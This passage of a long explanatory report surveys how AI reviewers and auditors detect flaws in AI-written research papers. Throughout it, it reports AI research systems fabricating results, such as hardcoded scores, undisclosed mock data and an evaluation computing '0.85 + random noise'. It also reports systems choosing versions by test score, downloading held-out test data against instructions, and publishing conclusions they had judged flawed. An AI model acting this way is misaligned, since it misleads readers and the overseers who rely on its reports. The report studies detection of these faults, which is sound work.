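Kim and colleagues then turned 78 of the papers into an automated benchmark, in which an AI grader replaces the scientists. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that are fully positive. Recall is the share of fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises, so finding a flaw that every human referee missed doesn't increase it. Newer models did not clearly do better. Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 39.0%, against 38.4% for Opus 4.5, and slightly lower precision. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than GPT-5.2 (93.8% against 88.9%) but lower recall (26.6% against 32.3%). The limit of five criticisms explains part of the low recall. In a version of the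 reviewer that allowed fifteen, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3%, with precision of 95.5%.

### Reviewers that see only the paper

The first experiments on AI reviewers without access to code relied on artificial errors, which proved easier to find than real ones. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes one in which Liu and Shah inserted a technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the 13 errors.

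*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers, all of which the papers' own authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models in the main test, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, so someone checking its list would go through about 16 reported errors for each real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, finding 10.1% of the errors. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again. The precision figures may be a little low because Son and colleagues counted every error outside their list as a false alarm, although their case studies suggested that models seldom found genuine new ones.

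SPOT contains few of the errors that data construction usually produces, because Son and colleagues removed any that only outside data or code would reveal. A bad merge could be included only if it left a trace in the paper, such as a sample size that differed between the text and a table. Of the 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between the text, tables and figures. The best model of early 2025 missed almost four-fifths of the errors, even though Son and colleagues had selected them to be findable from the paper alone.

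Newer systems do much better on the mathematical part. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each section, and another agent combines their reports. In one paper, Gemini alone failed to catch a false claim, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

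Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the 21.1% from 2025, which exaggerates the progress. The older figure covers every type of error in SPOT, including the duplicated images that o3 missed entirely. o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs within four attempts. The Google researchers also used a more lenient grader, which accepted different descriptions of the same error, though one of the researchers checked each of the grader's decisions. The new test measures recall alone, so it doesn't show how many false alarms accompanied the 26 correct finds.

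Surveys from two conferences roughly indicate how common false alarms are. Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted their papers to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML, one on machine learning. Among those who answered, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found substantial gaps in their theory, and 31% at ICML ran new experiments because of its comments. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. These authors knew their own work, so they could quickly dismiss a mistaken comment, but an editor or outside reader often couldn't.

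Proofs are also easier to review from the manuscript alone, because a mathematical paper is supposed to contain the whole argument and a reviewer can check each step. An empirical paper usually gives only a short account of its dataset. If it doesn't mention that some data were excluded, a reviewer with only the manuscript can't recover that information by using more computation.

### When the AI reviewer scores AI-written papers

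The same difficulty affects papers by AI research systems, which may include results that no experiment produced. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published machine learning paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper about the result. DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer that reads the manuscript, gave the system's 18 papers an average score of 5.30 out of 10. The averages for five earlier systems were between 2.75 and 4.50.

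For one of the three published methods, the researchers chose as the best a paper that DeepReviewer had scored 6, although it had given others 6.25 and 6.50. They read the higher-scoring papers and found more invented numbers and claims than in the one they chose. This is a single comparison, and DeepReviewer is a small model by current standards, but it shows that a paper with more fabrications can get a higher score.

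Miyai and colleagues looked for fabrications by comparing the manuscripts with the code and the experimental results. In their risk report, they list detecting fabricated descriptions as one of the difficulties. Ablation studies, which remove one part of a method and measure how much worse it performs, show why the comparison is necessary. If a system makes up a plausible row in an ablation table, the rest of the manuscript might not contradict it, but a check of the results folder would show that the experiment was never run. AI reviewers have accepted fabricated papers, and Ananya (2026) described their weaknesses for general readers in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

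Genuine results can also mislead. Jr. AI Scientist could make up to 50 rounds of changes to its method, and it stopped once a version beat the original. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of its successes may have been luck. The final table doesn't show how many attempts came before the successful one. In an audit of two other AI research systems, a model that saw only the finished papers detected hidden faults of this kind no better than chance.

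## Auditing two AI research systems with and without their logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two open-source systems for machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, with and without their logs.

Luo and colleagues looked for four flaws. A system might choose easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), let test data leak into training, report only the performance measure that makes its method look best, or run many experiments and publish the one with the best test score. Human researchers do all of these things too, but the two systems leave records, so Luo and colleagues could compare each paper with what the system had done.

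### A test with a known maximum score

They invented a task that, as far as they knew, could not have appeared in any language model's training data. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, for example that the row contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red. Rows that meet every condition are labelled "accept", and the rest are labelled "reject". The research system has to develop a program that learns to predict the labels from examples.

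The data came in three parts, with 20,000 rows for training the program, 5,000 for validation (comparing versions and adjusting settings) and 10,000 for a final test. To catch systems that used the test rows too early, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. They did this in all three parts in half the runs, and only in the validation and test parts in the other half. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it would score 80% or 70% on the test. Because the flips were random, studying the training rows couldn't raise that score. A score well above that meant the system had either seen the test labels or used a different test.

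In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had trained on the test rows. In these runs, and in a fifth run that scored 80.3%, it used a smaller sample of the data or made its own dataset, although its instructions included a script for loading the real one. A dataset the system made itself has no flipped labels, which probably explains the perfect scores.

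Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit only once, scoring 71% where the maximum was 70%. It had tested on only part of the data, and a one-point excess can occur by chance if the sample is small enough. In another run with a 70% maximum, it switched to a made-up dataset and scored 66%. The reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. The switch was detectable only from the run's records, because the score was within the system's usual range. Its other nine runs at that noise level scored between 50.4% and 71%.

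Neither of these two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change of data, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. Anyone reading the paper with the 66% result would assume it described the supplied benchmark. Even the four extreme scores were suspicious only to people who knew about the flipped labels, since a referee who saw 100% on an artificial puzzle might reasonably have concluded it was easy.

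### How the systems chose datasets and results

In a separate test, Luo and colleagues gave each system 20 versions of the puzzle, from very easy to very hard, and asked it to choose four for evaluating its method. The versions had random five-letter names and appeared in a new random order each time. A previous best score appeared next to each name, and easier versions had higher scores.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in 350 of 1,000 plans, and 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share fell to 18.0% when Luo and colleagues left out the previous scores. The instructions asked for datasets to be justified by the method's strengths, which may have encouraged the easy choices. Readers can't tell from a paper whether its four datasets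 were chosen for good reasons or for their position on a list. Agent Laboratory's habit became visible only over hundreds of runs with the list reshuffled.

List order also affected which accuracy measures Agent Laboratory reported. The task had two equally valid ones, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. In all 20 runs whose instructions listed the shape measure first, the system reported only that one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system picked a measure because it made the results look better.

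The last experiment tested how the systems decide which result to publish. The test score should be a final check. If a researcher tries many methods on the test data and keeps the best one, its score is partly luck. Suppose 20 programs guess at random on 1,000 test items. Each should score about 50%, but the best will usually score about 53%, and a paper that reports only that score will seem to show a weak signal.

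Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and picked five versions of each project, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores. They reversed only the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. Each system chose a version to continue with or report, 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed test scores.

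| | Chose the best version in training and validation | Chose the worst version in training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original test scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The training and validation scores were the same in both conditions, so a system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same versions in both. The AI Scientist v2 instead went from never choosing the worst version to choosing it about half the time. The damage is probably smaller in real projects, because a version that does well on the test data usually does well in validation too. But the published score still comes from choosing among competing versions, which the paper may not mention.

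### The audit by a language model

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the task description, the finished paper and a list of warning signs for one flaw, and answered yes or no. In a second condition, it also received the code and the trace logs.

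| Flaw | Paper only: accuracy | True positives | False positives | With logs and code: accuracy | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting by test score | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
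| All four | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged 47.0% of flawed projects and 44.3% of sound ones. The two rates were nearly equal, and they should be equal if a paper contains no information about a flaw, as in the payroll example. For data leakage, the auditor flagged sound projects more often than flawed ones.

Logs and code made the auditor much more accurate, but its false positive rate of 30.0% is still a serious problem when most papers are sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers have a particular flaw. From the papers alone, the auditor would flag 94 of the flawed papers and about 354 of the 800 sound ones. About 21% of its flags would be correct, barely better than the 20% expected from picking papers at random. With logs and code, it would flag about 157 flawed papers and 240 sound ones, and about 39% of its flags would be correct.

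Logs and code improve the auditor's clean verdicts more than its flags. Among papers it doesn't flag, about 19% would have the flaw if it saw only the paper, and about 7% if it also saw the logs and code. An editor could therefore use the full audit to decide which papers need less attention, but not to reject the papers it flags.

A journal would also want to check for all four flaws at once. If the mistakes are independent, about 77% of sound papers would get at least one false flag even with full records, based on the false positive rates in the table (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73).

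### What the comparison can and can't support

Some of the gain comes from how Luo and colleagues built the examples. Data leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, then edited the logs to match. They deliberately put the evidence in the code and logs, and the paper may have contained no sign of it. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points for these two flaws. It rose by 15 points for easy benchmarks and 16.5 for selection by test score, where the systems had produced more of the flaws themselves. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

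Each prompt also named the flaw and described its signs, which is help a referee wouldn't get. Finding an unspecified fault in the same logs would be harder. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model even by 2025 standards, and a stronger one might have made better use of the papers and logs. The prompt printed for selection by test score ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying error. If the experiment used the same wording, it may have made the auditor less accurate.

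The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of logs from the effect of code either. An auditor could find a bad data split from the code alone, but would probably need a log to see how many runs came before the published one. A journal that already asks for code would need to know how much the logs add, and it can't work that out from these figures.

### Stronger auditors

The closest later test used much stronger models. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, compared the records of their AI research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, with those of another system, Kosmos, and of a coding agent that worked in a loop. All three had developed programs to classify stars that vary in brightness. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's reported findings and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the altered claims.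 The researchers scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which reaches 1 only if the auditor finds every altered claim and flags nothing else.

The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full records. With only the altered reports, it scored 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for Kosmos and 0.32 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered ones. It was a far stronger model than Luo's auditor but still needed the records, because changing one number in a consistent report often leaves no sign of the change.

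Audits missed some errors even when they had the records. One altered Kosmos claim raised the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary only pointed to. Queen and colleagues removed a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission, although the evidence was still there, spread across several experiments.

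These results probably overstate what an auditor could do with unaltered research. Each altered claim contradicted a record that was still correct, so the auditor had to look up a fact rather than judge whether a method was sound. Queen and colleagues were also testing their own system. But in one audit, an agent found a real fault when it traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions about proteins to held-out test data that the system had downloaded against its instructions. The agent also identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the controls and reran the later rounds.

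Eight people also had an hour each to find errors planted in a paper by DiscoveryAgent. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The four who also had the full records and an AI agent to search them found 3.5 on average. The groups were tiny, and the second had both more material and more help, but an hour spent reading a large body of unfamiliar code is evidently a poor audit.

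Stronger models help more when the flaw appears in the text. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine learning papers and introduced one design flaw into each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. They asked models which version was sounder, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with about 43% for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 25% for random guessing.

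Choosing between two versions is easier than judging a single paper, though Ebadian and colleagues had removed the pairs that models found easiest. The models still sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific or because it openly disclosed the step that made it unsound. The text contained everything they needed to choose correctly, so a better model could do better, but better reading would not have shown that Agent Laboratory's 66% came from invented data.

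### Publishing logs and linking numbers to code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper by an AI research system. Mo (2026) gives a more general reason in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Readers trust a human scientist's account partly because colleagues can question her and a false answer can damage her career. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its explanation may not match what it did. Mo therefore wants research software to record prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, but concedes that this takes storage and computing time and can expose private data. According to Mo, no major journal requires authors to submit such records.

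Many developers don't publish their logs either. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of systems released code and 38% released seeds or traces. Releasing either seeds or traces was enough to count, so the share with complete logs may be lower still.

Some systems go further and connect each claim to its evidence. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one, data-to-paper, which takes a dataset through 17 steps to a finished paper. The system records every step so that someone can replay the run. In the later papers it generated, a reader can click on a number and trace it to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

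These links show where a number came from, not whether the code was right. One test dataset, on coronavirus infections among healthcare workers, came in two files. Working alone, data-to-paper merged the files incorrectly or mishandled the time intervals, which distorted the data. With about 15 short comments from a person, the system produced a sound analysis. The team added the clickable links after producing these papers, but the links would have worked just as well with the bad merge. They would have helped a reader who suspected an error find it, but would not have alerted other readers to it.

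Even on simple datasets and goals, 10% to 20% of the papers that data-to-paper produced had fundamental errors. Those error rates are out of date because the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, but using a better model doesn't change what a link can prove.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of that name that applies the same idea while it writes. Every factual claim in its working draft carries a tag that points to a line in a log, a score file, a citation or an experimental result. A program checks that the source exists and that the reported score matches the best run, and a language model looks for exaggeration and unfair comparisons. The system removes the tags from the final paper, so an outside reader still needs the underlying records to check the claims. Meng and colleagues also compared papers from several systems with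 the accompanying code and found frequent mismatches.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured what such links can catch, using a checking system Dong built. The test used 74 small scientific programs, each with a run log, a results file and a report. Dong made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 copies the files disagreed with one another, and in the other 25 the same wrong result appeared in all three files. An automatic check that every number matched its source caught all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones.

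A language model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct answer from the code, though two of its objections rested on wrong calculations. It could work out the answers because the programs were short and the code and its inputs determined the result. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that were meant to be sound. Dong examined those 12 and found that eight had real defects, which Dong had introduced by accident. A false positive rate can therefore partly reflect mistakes in the test, and this may also be true of Luo's 30.0%.

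Dong ran a similar experiment on data, with 140 small tables that each contained a planted fault. A set of fixed rules, written from the tables' documentation, caught 92 of the faults, the language model caught 65, and together they caught 112. In one table of chemical data, the model flagged an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible because the radii spanned 135 picometres. Dong had converted that one value to a different unit. But the model missed the fault in all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column. Shuffling leaves the values plausible but attaches them to the wrong rows, as a bad merge can.

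### What a complete log leaves out

An ordinary log can omit the choices that matter most. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that records should include not only program steps but also rejected candidates, their scores, decisions to keep or drop candidates, and any human intervention. Of the flaws that Luo and colleagues studied, these additions would help most with selection by test score.

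*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that a system designed to preserve its evidence did better in an audit than its rivals, mostly because fewer of its claims were impossible to verify. Better records didn't guarantee that the claims were true, so someone still had to check each one.

Other influences never enter the log. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system for research on four-legged robots that saves every consultation and revision. Its records omit conversations with collaborators elsewhere and the interviews with a researcher that shaped which experiments it would favour. If a colleague suggests over lunch that a group of cases looks unreliable, the log may show only an instruction to exclude them.

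People can also change logs. Luo and colleagues did so when they planted data leakage, and their auditor had no independent copy to compare against. A journal that relied on logs would need logging software that authors can't easily alter, or a copy of the logs held by someone else from the start.

Even an untouched log usually begins when the research system receives its data. A log of the MIT student's analysis could have listed every calculation on the file of 1,018 scientists, but it would have started after the file was made, so somebody would still have had to ask the company where the file came from.

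## Checking the numbers in AI-written papers against their code

Far more AI research systems release their code than their logs, so an outsider who wants to check an AI-written paper often has only the paper and its code. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that automates this kind of check. It uses a coding agent, which is given the paper and its code, to test every number the paper reports as a result.

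### How FabScore reaches a verdict

The agent starts by listing the paper's claims. Each number in a table, each figure, and each additional number in the text of the results section counts as one claim. The agent is instructed to skip statements without a number. It also skips anything the researchers set rather than measured, such as the sample size or the split between training and test data.

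Next, the agent reads the paper and the code without running anything. It looks for contradictions, such as a paper that describes one model while the code loads another, or a table whose values differ from those in a saved log. This settles some claims. For the others, the agent runs the smallest part of the code that would test the claim and compares the output with the paper. Each claim then receives one of six verdicts:

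| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper's description |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the reported number differs from what the code produces |
| No code files | The agent finds no code or saved output for the claim |
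| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds something relevant, but too little to decide |
| Verified | The code, a saved output or a fresh run supports the claim |

If more than one kind of fabrication applies, the agent records the one that comes first in the table. Chen and colleagues group "no code files" and "insufficient evidence" as unverifiable. Missing code alone never counts as fabrication, because the agent must find something that contradicts the paper.

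Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" more broadly than usual, to mean any mismatch between paper and code, whatever the intent. A wrong formula or a bug that crashes the program counts as experiment fabrication. The rates below therefore mix honest mistakes with invented results.

### Mismatches in 144 papers

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 AI-generated papers. Three research systems produced 90 of them: The AI Scientist (2024), an earlier version of the system Luo and colleagues audited; MLR-Agent (2025); and FARS (2026). The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author but allowed people to help. This group consisted of all 27 accepted submissions with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

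The papers contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of them, could not verify 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated. Experiment fabrication accounted for 16.8% of all claims, result fabrication for 3.0% and data fabrication for 1.4%.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
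| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Fabricated claims made up 11.7% of all claims in the accepted conference papers and 53.6% in the rejected ones. The real gap may be a good deal smaller, because the agent could check less than a third of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could check, about 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

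The last column partly reflects length. Accepted conference papers contained 90 claims on average and MLR-Agent papers only 18, so the conference papers had many more chances to have at least one mismatch. Still, 16 of the 27 accepted papers had one, even though selection was fairly strict. Trehan and Chopra (2026) report in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* that the conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Their own accepted paper was reviewed by three AI reviewers and a human expert, and the organisers audited its code. If the organisers audited the other accepted papers too, they let many mismatches through.

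Data fabrication was rare, and about 72 of the 99 cases came from MLR-Agent. There were none from FARS or from The AI Scientist, which worked with fixed datasets and ready-made code templates. Many machine learning papers test a method on a standard dataset that someone else has already cleaned, so there is little data construction to get wrong. The 1.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to fields where researchers collect and merge their own records.

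### Mock data and a hardcoded success rate

One conference submission claimed that its method for finding anomalies in networks that change over time improved F1 by 15–30% over existing methods on real datasets. The agent found no such comparison in the code. Instead, the program contained hard-coded F1 scores for the method (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65), with a comment labelling the code as creating synthetic data for demonstration. Chen and colleagues attribute 64.6% of data fabrications to the use of mock data in place of the real data a paper describes. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had sometimes made the same substitution without disclosing it.

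Another submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. The paper defined this as the share of episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the system reached its goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script didn't count episodes at all. It calculated

success rate = 0.85 + random noise

Rerunning this script would give roughly 85% again, with a believable spread from run to run, so an ordinary computational reproduction would have passed it. A checker had to read the code to see that the number wasn't based on any episodes. Hardcoded or simulated values like these account for 44.6% of experiment fabrications, wrong formulas for 24.0%, and code that skips or reorders steps in the paper's method for 18.8%.

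Fabricated results were usually easier to find. One FARS paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points, while its results file recorded 2.2. In 85.9% of fabricated-result cases, the reported number conflicted with a saved log or output, and only 10.2% were found through a new run.

Chen and colleagues suspect that AI systems propose experiments too complex for them to implement and then take shortcuts. They infer this from the finished code, but Trehan and Chopra watched it happen. In 2025 they attempted four projects with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Claude models as programmers. One plan combined two published methods for training a system to plan inside a learned simulation. The training run hit its time limits with 1% of the steps complete. The coding agent treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the script around a simpler, more familiar method. If a system then writes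 its paper from the original plan, the paper will describe a different experiment from the one that was run.

Trehan and Chopra abandoned that project when they evaluated its output. They had followed the work as it happened, whereas a reader of the finished paper would have had to compare it with the code.

### How many mismatches FabScore misses

Six AI researchers checked the fabrications FabScore reported in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each one separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 out of 144, a precision of 98.6%. The agent, here and in all the results above, was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers could see its verdicts and explanations while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But the agent had to cite particular files or functions, so they could check the evidence themselves.

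An agent can achieve high precision by reporting only the most obvious cases. Chen and colleagues didn't measure recall, because that would have required people to search every paper for all its mismatches. Their test of a second agent offers a clue, though. On the same 30 papers, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, reported 337 fabrications, of which the researchers confirmed 270 (80.1%). If both agents had judged the same list of claims, the papers would contain at least 270 real fabrications, and the recall of Claude Code could be no higher than

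142 / 270 = 53%

The two agents may have worked from different lists. In the software Chen and colleagues released, the choice of agent is a setting in the extraction step as well as in the later ones, so each agent probably drew up its own list. If Codex listed more of the numbers that came from one faulty script, its count would rise even if it found no more faults. Chen and colleagues don't report how many claims each agent extracted from the 30 papers, or in how many papers each found a fabrication, though either figure would help to settle this. But both agents presumably followed the same detailed extraction rules, and only very different lists could explain the whole gap of 128. Claude Code probably missed many mismatches, but 53% is only a rough estimate of its best possible recall.

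Many of Codex's extra accusations weren't plainly wrong either. The researchers rejected 67, but in 54 of those they thought the evidence was too thin to decide whether an experiment had been fabricated, as Codex alleged. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because a false accusation of fabrication is serious, but someone who only wants a list of numbers to look into might reasonably prefer Codex.

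*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Human volunteers reviewed 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw outputs, and flagged integrity problems in 39 (27.9%). By comparison, FabScore found fabrications in 3 of the 30 FARS papers it checked (10%).

The reviewers looked for more than FabScore does, including invented citations and unfair experimental designs. Chance also matters with so few papers, since 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 27%. But the reviewers also flagged faults that FabScore should be able to find. Twenty of their 282 reviews flagged invented methods or baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), and 16 flagged fabricated results. FabScore reported no experiment fabrications in its FARS papers, fewer than those reviews would suggest.

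Human reviewers with full access also miss problems, or disagree about what counts as one. For one of the better-rated FARS papers, only one of three reviewers raised an integrity concern about the underlying files.

### What a verified number leaves open

FabScore compares a paper with its code, so it can't detect an error that appears in both. Suppose an AI system had written the payroll study and stated in the paper that it kept only people who appeared in both the participant list and the payroll records. If the code did the same and returned +2, FabScore would verify the number, even though the merge had dropped the unemployed worker.

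The verdict therefore depends heavily on how the paper describes the data. A vague description gives the agent less to contradict, and an author can remove a mismatch by rewording the description without changing the code. More accurate wording would still help readers, since a labour economist who reads that the study kept only people with payroll records can object to that choice.

The rules for listing claims make errors in data construction even harder to catch. Because the agent skips sample sizes and data splits when it lists claims, it never checks "three trained workers" as a separate claim. It may notice a wrong count while testing a result that depends on that count. It may also accept a saved output without rerunning the code, so it hasn't always reproduced the numbers it verifies.

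FARS has the best score in the table, and it checks its own drafts in a similar way. Before finishing a paper, it links each central claim to the experiments behind it and compares the numbers with the saved results. This probably helps to explain why 97.9% of its claims passed. Even so, Tang and colleagues report that reviewers gave its papers an average rating of 3.17 out of 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance, and no reviewer gave any paper more than 6. In 22.7% of the reviews, the reviewer described a problem with the design of an experiment, such as a confounded comparison or the omission of unfavourable runs. The numbers in a paper can match its code despite such problems.

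*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to find out whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. The agent used a real dataset, split it correctly by date and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of variation that a model explains, was 0.076, and the agent had noted that values above 0.6 were typical. When the agent reviewed its own work, it called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% at the start of the abstract. FabScore would presumably verify that figure, because the code produces it.

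### What the conference's AI reviewers noticed

FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the 54 Agents4Science submissions. AI reviewers had already assessed the submissions, so Chen and colleagues could use a language model to check whether the reviews criticised these claims. The model classified 13.8% of the claims as criticised.

The reviewers criticised 51.9% of data fabrications, 32.5% of result fabrications and 10.2% of experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that caught at least one fabrication, 63.3% did so by pointing out a contradiction within the paper. Only two (4.1%) relied on a difference between the text and the code.

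The comparison is somewhat hard on the reviewers. They got credit for catching a claim only if they criticised it specifically, and the affected submissions averaged 27 fabricated claims each. A reviewer who questioned a whole experiment in one sentence might have got credit for few of its numbers. The test also covers only fabrications that FabScore found, so it can't show what the AI reviewers noticed and FabScore missed.

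Still, reading the paper more carefully would often not have been enough. The success rate of 85.5%, for example, does not look suspicious, and its definition was sound. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested did find such contradictions between a paper and its code when they had the code and opened it.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, also scored the FARS papers higher than human volunteers did. It gave them an average of 5.00 out of 10, while the volunteers, who had the code and logs, gave an average of 3.23 per paper. Their rubrics differed somewhat, so access to the files may explain only part of the difference.

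### Mismatches in newer agents

AI systems from 2024 and 2025 wrote most of the papers in the FabScore study. Fei and colleagues tested more recent systems in August 2026, including agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They turned published research in seven fields into 100 tasks and withheld the published findings. They then gave every task to eight combinations of model and agent software, which produced 800 runs. A judging agent searched each run's report, code, data and logs for 45 kinds of failure.

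In 72.1% of the runs, it found that the code differed from the method in the report. In 60.5%, the report contained claims that the agent's work did not support. These shares are much higher than FabScore's for FARS, but the tasks were more varied and the judge counted any discrepancy in a run, even if it affected no particular number.

Better models reduced some failures more than others. The judge found invented results in only 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max. Unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight combinations. Fei and colleagues doubt that stronger models will eliminate these claims, because the agents can already compare a report with their own files but aren't required to. The low mismatch rate in FARS fits this explanation, since its developers built such a comparison into the writing process. But requiring agents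 to look for problems isn't enough if they can ignore what they find. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway.

Fei and colleagues checked their judge against human experts on 50 runs. It found 80.7% of the failures that the experts had identified, with a precision of 85.4%. Claude Opus 5, a capable model, found 63.5% with a precision of 70.2% when it read only the transcript of each run in a single pass. The judge had a detailed rubric and many steps to work in as well as the extra files, so its better results can't be attributed to the files alone. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the list of failures, which may have made the judge's results better than they would be on new runs.

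Even running the code can mislead a checker. One task asked an agent to search for the arrangement that would minimise errors in a quantum computer. The agent submitted a program that contained a working search, but unless the user changed a setting, the program skipped the search and wrote out a stored answer. A checker who ran the program and skimmed its code would get the reported answer and see a working search. To discover that the search had not produced that answer, the checker had to trace which branch of the program ran.

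## Human and AI-led teams searching for known data errors

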